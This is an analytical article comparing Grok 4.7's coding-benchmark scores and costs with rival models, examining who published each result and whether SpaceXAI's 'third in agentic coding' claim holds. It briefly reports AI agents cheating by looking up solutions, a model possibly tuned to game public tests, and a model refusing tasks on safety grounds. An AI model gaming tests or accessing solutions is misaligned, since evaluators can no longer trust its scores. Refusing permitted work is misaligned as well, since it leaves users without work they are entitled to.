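Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models, found that Grok 4.7 cost about $3.74 per task at Extra High effort, twice as much as Grok 4.6 at its default setting. In the company's overall ranking of 27 October, no SpaceXAI model ranked in the top six. SpaceXAI's own published scores put Grok 4.7 roughly level with GPT-5.6 Sol on two other coding tests, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and DeepSWE v1.1, but 20 points behind Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench.

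### Who published each result

An independent evaluator runs its own tests and does not belong to the model's maker. This definition excludes Cursor, which SpaceX owns, and the sites that copy Cursor's numbers.

When a developer runs a test written by outsiders on its own model, the result isn't independent, because the developer chooses the harness, the effort level and which run to publish.

| Result for Grok 4.7 | Who published it | Independent |
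|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 4.0, 46.3% | Cursor and SpaceXAI | No |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, 38.0% | SpaceXAI | No, but outsiders wrote the test |
| DeepSWE v1.1, 71.0% | SpaceXAI | No |
| Intelligence Index 4.3.2, $3.74 per task | Artificial Analysis | Yes |
| AA-Omniscience, 47% accuracy | Artificial Analysis | Yes |

### How Artificial Analysis builds its rankings

Artificial Analysis has two main rankings. The Intelligence Index covers general ability, and the Coding Agent Index covers software work.

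When Artificial Analysis tested Grok 4.7 in September, its Intelligence Index (version 4.3.2) was a weighted average of ten tests. Only two were mainly about programming: Terminal-Bench 4.0 and SciCode, which tests scientific programming. The others covered office work, long documents, physics and general knowledge.

Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of its index on 27 October. Coding makes up a quarter of the score, so a model could be among the best at programming and still rank low overall. FrontierCode 2.0 counts for 15% and Terminal-Bench 4.0 for 10%, which means a 10-point gain on Terminal-Bench raises a model's index score by one point.

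The Coding Agent Index is closer to what CursorBench measures. Version 2.1 gives equal weight to three tests, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard*:

| Test | Type of work | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode-AA 2.0 | Changes to software projects | 132 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | Work through typed commands | 66 |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA | Technical questions and answers | 124 |

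Agents attempt each task three times, and the score is the average. Because the three tests have equal weight but different sizes, one Terminal-Bench task affects the index about twice as much as a task from either of the other two tests. An attempt scores zero if the agent cheats, for example by looking up the solution.

With these numbers of tasks, an index score near 50 has a calculated standard error of about 3 points. As with CursorBench, the error is smaller when two models are tested on the same tasks, but a gap of one or two points is still weak evidence that one model is better.

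### The cost of Grok 4.7 outside Cursor

Digital Matters' *Grok 4.7* (2026) reports the costs that Artificial Analysis measured on the Intelligence Index. Grok 4.7 averaged about $3.74 per task at Extra High, compared with $1.86 for Grok 4.6 at its default, High. With both models at High, Grok 4.7 cost roughly $2.73 per task, about 47% more than Grok 4.6.

These figures help to settle a question that Cursor's own results left open. Grok 4.7 was slightly cheaper than Grok 4.6 at High effort on CursorBench 4.0, but much more expensive on version 4.1. Artificial Analysis' result is closer to the later one:

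| Settings | CursorBench 4.0 | CursorBench 4.1 | Intelligence Index 4.3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models at High | −10% | +61% | +47% |
| Grok 4.7 at Extra High, Grok 4.6 at High | +16% | +138% | +101% |

The figures compare Grok 4.7's cost per task with Grok 4.6's. The index uses different tasks, so the percentages need not match. But two of the three measurements show a large increase, which suggests the launch figures were unusually favorable to Grok 4.7.

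Differences in caching may be the reason. Artificial Analysis continuously measures the share of a model's input that typically comes from cache, and calculates costs from that instead of the share in a single test run. A run with unusually good or bad caching therefore affects its figures less.

Digital Matters also reports that Grok 4.7 wrote about twice as many output tokens as Grok 4.6 on the same work, and attributes the higher cost to this. The extra output can explain only a small part of the increase. Grok 4.6 wrote about 36,000 tokens per task at High, according to Artificial Analysis' Japanese-language comparison of Grok 4.6 and Sonnet 5. Doubling that would add 22 cents at $6 per million tokens, but the cost rose by $1.88. Most of the rest must have come from reading input tokens, as on CursorBench.

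Grok 4.7 at Extra High cost half as much per task as Claude Fable 5.1, but more than GPT-6 Astra and over 80% more than GPT-5.6 Sol. On 9 September, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gave costs of $7.63 per task for Fable 5.1 and $3.26 for Astra, both at Max. It also put Astra's cost about 60% above Sol's, which makes Sol's roughly $2.04. SpaceXAI's slogan, "half the price of comparable models", therefore holds here only against Fable 5.1. The index may have changed slightly between the measurements, though probably not enough to close the gap with Sol.

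Astra and Fable 5.1 shared first place on the index with 53 points. Because Astra cost less per task than Grok 4.7, which cost $3.74, Grok 4.7 would have needed more than 53 points to be on the index's price-performance frontier. SpaceXAI made its claim only for CursorBench, where Astra has no result, so the claim may not carry over to general work.

Artificial Analysis also tested the models' knowledge. Cross (2026), in *Grok 4.7 Agents Score 46.3% Coding, 19.6% Legal Success*, reports that Grok 4.7 answered 47% of the questions on AA-Omniscience correctly and had a hallucination rate of 29%. This means that when it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 29% of the time instead of admitting that it didn't know, so it got about 15% of all the questions wrong. Its hallucination rate was well below Astra's 51% and Sol's 92%, but the test has no long coding tasks, so it doesn't show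 whether Grok 4.7 is as careful when it works as an agent.

### Why Grok 4.6 scored 61, then 44, then 31

Artificial Analysis changes its index often, and scores from different versions can't be compared. Grok 4.6 has had three very different scores since August:

| Time | Index version | Setting | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 August | Probably 4.1.1 | Not stated | 61 | $0.84 |
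| September | Probably 4.3.2 | High | 44 | $1.86 |
| After 27 October | 5.0.2 | Extra High | 31 | $4.68 |

The first row comes from the launch article by Artificial Analysis (2026), and the last comes from Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6*, which still tracks the model but recommends Grok 4.7. The September score is listed with the same $1.86 cost that Digital Matters reports for version 4.3.2, so it very likely comes from that version.

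The model's score fell because the tests got harder, and other models' scores fell too. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had 59 points in July. On 9 September it had 47. Costs also rose, so comparing them across versions can be misleading. Grok 4.7 cost $3.74 on version 4.3.2 and Grok 4.6 cost $4.68 on version 5.0.2, which makes the newer model look cheaper, although it was more expensive on the same tests.

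However, Grok 4.6 lost ground to its rivals. In August it was level with Sol and 2 points behind the leader, Opus 5. In September it was 3 points behind Sol and 9 behind the leaders. On version 5.0.2 it was 13 points below the median of the models that Artificial Analysis considers comparable.

One possible explanation is that Grok 4.6 had been tuned to public tests. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave more weight to tests with hidden answers, partly to prevent this kind of gaming. But Grok 4.6 did well on some hidden tests, including a private set of business automation tasks, where it scored 67% to Astra's 69%.

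It was weaker in long technical work. In August, Grok 4.6 scored 88.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, in line with the best models, but on Terminal-Bench 4.0 it scored 21%, about half of Sol's 40%. It also fell from first place to the middle of the CursorBench ranking when Cursor added long tasks. These two separately developed tests suggest that Grok 4.6 was much better at short coding tasks than at long ones.

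### Terminal-Bench 4.0

Terminal-Bench gives an agent a computer that it controls by typing commands. The agent might have to repair a program, set up a service or process data. Automatic tests then check the result and mark each attempt as a pass or a fail.

Version 4.0 has 66 tasks, and agents have up to eight hours for each. Terminal-Bench's maintainers set the limits on time, memory and processing power by running the tasks with far more than the agents needed, then looking for limits that didn't affect the scores. The strongest models now rarely or never run out of time, so the time limit is unlikely to explain a low score. Most of the remaining errors occur because a model refuses a task or exceeds its output limit.

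Anyone can download and run the tasks, which is impossible with CursorBench, but solutions can also spread online and enter training data. The maintainers aren't entirely independent of the companies they test, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Z.ai and SpaceX's AI division all gave grants for the leaderboard runs. Because these sponsors compete with each other, the maintainers have less reason to favor one of them.

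The published scores for Grok 4.7 and its main rivals are:

| Model and setting | Score from SpaceXAI | Score from Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra Max | Not listed | 59% |
| Fable 5.1 Max | 57.9% | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Max | 37.3% | 40% |
| Grok 4.6 High | 20.3% | 21% |

SpaceXAI reports a score of 38.0% for Grok 4.7 at Extra High. The score it reports for Grok 4.6 is within a point of the independent one, which makes the Grok 4.7 figure more believable. SpaceXAI also reports a higher score for Fable 5.1 than Artificial Analysis does, so it doesn't seem to have understated the score of its strongest listed rival.

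Grok 4.7's score of 38.0% corresponds to about 25 of the 66 tasks, compared with 13 for Grok 4.6 and 38 for Fable 5.1. If each pair of models had different results on a third of the tasks, the standard error of the gap between them would be about 7 points. The 17.7-point gain over Grok 4.6 and the 19.9-point deficit to Fable 5.1 would then both be too large to attribute to chance. The 0.7-point lead over Sol equals about half a task, and Sol would be ahead if Artificial Analysis' score for it were used instead.

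This is the best evidence outside CursorBench that Grok 4.7 improved at long coding work. The score nearly doubled, a much bigger change than the 4.9 to 5.9 points on CursorBench. Part of the gain may come from the higher effort setting, as in SpaceXAI's CursorBench comparison, though moving Grok 4.6 from High to Extra High added only one point there.

Grok 4.7 had caught up with OpenAI's previous model but was still below the top. OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, which SpaceXAI left out of this comparison, solved about 39 of the 66 tasks in Artificial Analysis' test.

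### DeepSWE v1.1

The results were very different on DeepSWE, another software engineering test. In SpaceXAI's table, Grok 4.7 scored 71.0%, slightly ahead of Fable 5.1 at 70.0% and behind GPT-5.6 Sol at 72.7%. Grok 4.6 scored 65.2%.

Grok 4.7's score is from High effort, while SpaceXAI used Extra High for the model's other results. The company marks the exception with an asterisk but doesn't explain it. Extra High may have scored lower, or SpaceXAI may not have finished that run. Grok 4.6 was also tested at High, so the 5.8-point gain compares the two Grok models more fairly than the gains on CursorBench and Terminal-Bench do.

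DeepSWE did not separate the leading models well. In Artificial Analysis' own runs, all four, including Grok 4.7, scored between 68% and 73%. GPT-6 Astra scored 68% and the older Sol scored 72%, although Astra was far ahead on Terminal-Bench. Most of the tasks that models still fail may be either very hard or faulty, or the test may measure a skill that newer models haven't improved much. Either way, Grok 4.7's one-point lead over Fable 5.1 is weak evidence that it was better at programming.

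Artificial Analysis used DeepSWE in the Coding Agent Index in September. By version 2.1, FrontierCode had taken its place.

### FrontierCode 2.0

FrontierCode 2.0 is probably the closest outside equivalent to CursorBench. Cognition wrote it, and Artificial Analysis runs its own version. Agents change the code of open-source projects and are graded on whether the maintainers would accept the changes.

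Automatic tests check what the code does, and a language model grades it against a list of criteria. Failing any check marked "blocking" reduces the score for the whole attempt to zero, so a fix that works can still fail. CursorBench's grader also checks whether new code fits the project, but Cursor doesn't say whether one serious fault is enough to fail a task.

The test has its own conflict of interest, because Cognition competes with Cursor. Artificial Analysis reduces the problem by running the agents itself. It also uses Cognition's cheating detector, which combines fixed rules with a language model to find attempts in which the agent gained access to the solution.

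FrontierCode 2.0 came out around the time of the October index, a month after Grok 4.7, so SpaceXAI's launch claims didn't draw on it. A good result on it would support Grok 4.7 more strongly than another CursorBench score, because although both benchmarks keep their tasks private, neither FrontierCode's author nor its evaluator belongs to SpaceX.

### Was SpaceXAI third in agentic coding?

Musk said that Grok 4.7 put SpaceXAI third in agentic coding, behind Anthropic and OpenAI. He was ranking companies, so SpaceXAI could be third even if Grok 4.7 were fifth among models, behind four from Anthropic and OpenAI.

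That was almost exactly the position open to SpaceXAI in September. On 9 September, 12 days before the launch, Artificial Analysis gave these scores on the Coding Agent Index:

| Model | Developer | Score | Approximate cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 62 | $7.09 |
| Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 62 | $11.80 |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 60 | $10.10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 55 | $6.20 |
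| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 54 | Not stated |

All the costs except Astra's are calculated from the percentage differences Artificial Analysis gives. SpaceXAI had to beat Meta's 54 points to take third place among these companies.

SpaceXAI's own scores suggest that Grok 4.7 would have come close to Meta on the index. At the time, the index combined Terminal-Bench 4.0, DeepSWE and SWE-Atlas-QnA. A plain average of the three scores gives 62 for Astra, which matches its published total, and 54.3 for Sol, slightly below its published 55. Rounding in the three scores could explain the difference. By the same average, Grok 4.7, with 38.0% on Terminal-Bench and 71.0% on DeepSWE, would have needed about 53% on SWE-Atlas-QnA to reach 54 points. Sol scored 54% on that test and Astra 62%. If Grok 4.7 had matched Sol there, its index score would have been about 54, nearly level with Meta.

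The estimate is rough, because SpaceXAI's two scores are at different effort levels and Artificial Analysis might have got different results. It still shows that Musk's claim was plausible in late September, although third place probably depended on a margin too small to measure reliably. Artificial Analysis had already placed SpaceXAI alongside OpenAI and behind only Anthropic in August, but that ranking was for general ability and used easier tests.

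OpenAI was very likely still ahead of SpaceXAI in long coding work, given Astra's 59% on Terminal-Bench. CursorBench would have supported an even better position for Grok 4.7 at launch, since it beat every OpenAI model on Cursor's list, but that list had no GPT-6 model.

By late October, the claim was probably out of date. In the first ranking on version 5 of the Intelligence Index, Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55. Anthropic and OpenAI held the first five places and Google came next with Gemini 4 Argon at 50, so SpaceXAI could rank no higher than fourth among the companies.

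Three-quarters of that index is not about coding, so it can't disprove Musk's claim by itself, but the CursorBench results are also evidence against the claim. Gemini 4 Argon was 6.6 points ahead of Grok 4.7 on version 4.0 by 8 November, and Google was still ahead on the version 4.1 list of 1 December. Because Anthropic and Google are ahead on Cursor's own test and OpenAI's newest models are missing from it, SpaceXAI could reasonably claim fourth place at most.

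### Why the tests place Grok 4.7 differently

Grok 4.7's position against the same three models varies widely in SpaceXAI's launch table:

| Test | Against Grok 4.6 | Against GPT-5.6 Sol | Against Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 4.0 | +5.9 | +4.6 | −5.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | +17.7 | +0.7 | −19.9 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | +5.8 | −1.7 | +1.0 |

Much of the variation probably comes from how hard the tasks are for current models. Scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0 are widely spread, from 5% for Sonnet 5 at High to 59% for Astra in Artificial Analysis' results. On DeepSWE, the best models score so close together that their order could easily change.

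Both Grok models also do better against Sol on CursorBench, which uses short, incomplete requests from engineers, than on Terminal-Bench, where a program can check the results exactly. Grok 4.6 was 1.3 points behind Sol on CursorBench but 17 points behind on Terminal-Bench. This could be because training with Cursor made the models especially good at Cursor's kind of task, or because they are simply weak at command-line work, so the pattern doesn't prove that Cursor's test is biased.

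Each test also uses its own harness. Artificial Analysis ran OpenAI's Astra and Sol on Terminal-Bench 4.0 for both of its indices, and each model's two scores differed by three points. Astra scored 59% for the Intelligence Index and 56% for the Coding Agent Index, where it worked in OpenAI's Codex. Sol scored 40% and 37%. The difference amounts to only two tasks, so chance could explain it, but it is larger than the gap between Grok 4.7 and Sol on either Terminal-Bench or DeepSWE.

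How testers handle refusals can also change the ranking. Fable 5.1 sometimes declines a task on safety grounds, and Artificial Analysis then lets another Anthropic model take over. A tester who counts the refusal as a failure would give Fable 5.1 a lower score, even though its programming ability is the same. SpaceXAI doesn't say how it handled refusals. Its Terminal-Bench score for Fable 5.1 is 6 points higher than Artificial Analysis's, so the gap between the models depends partly on who ran the test.
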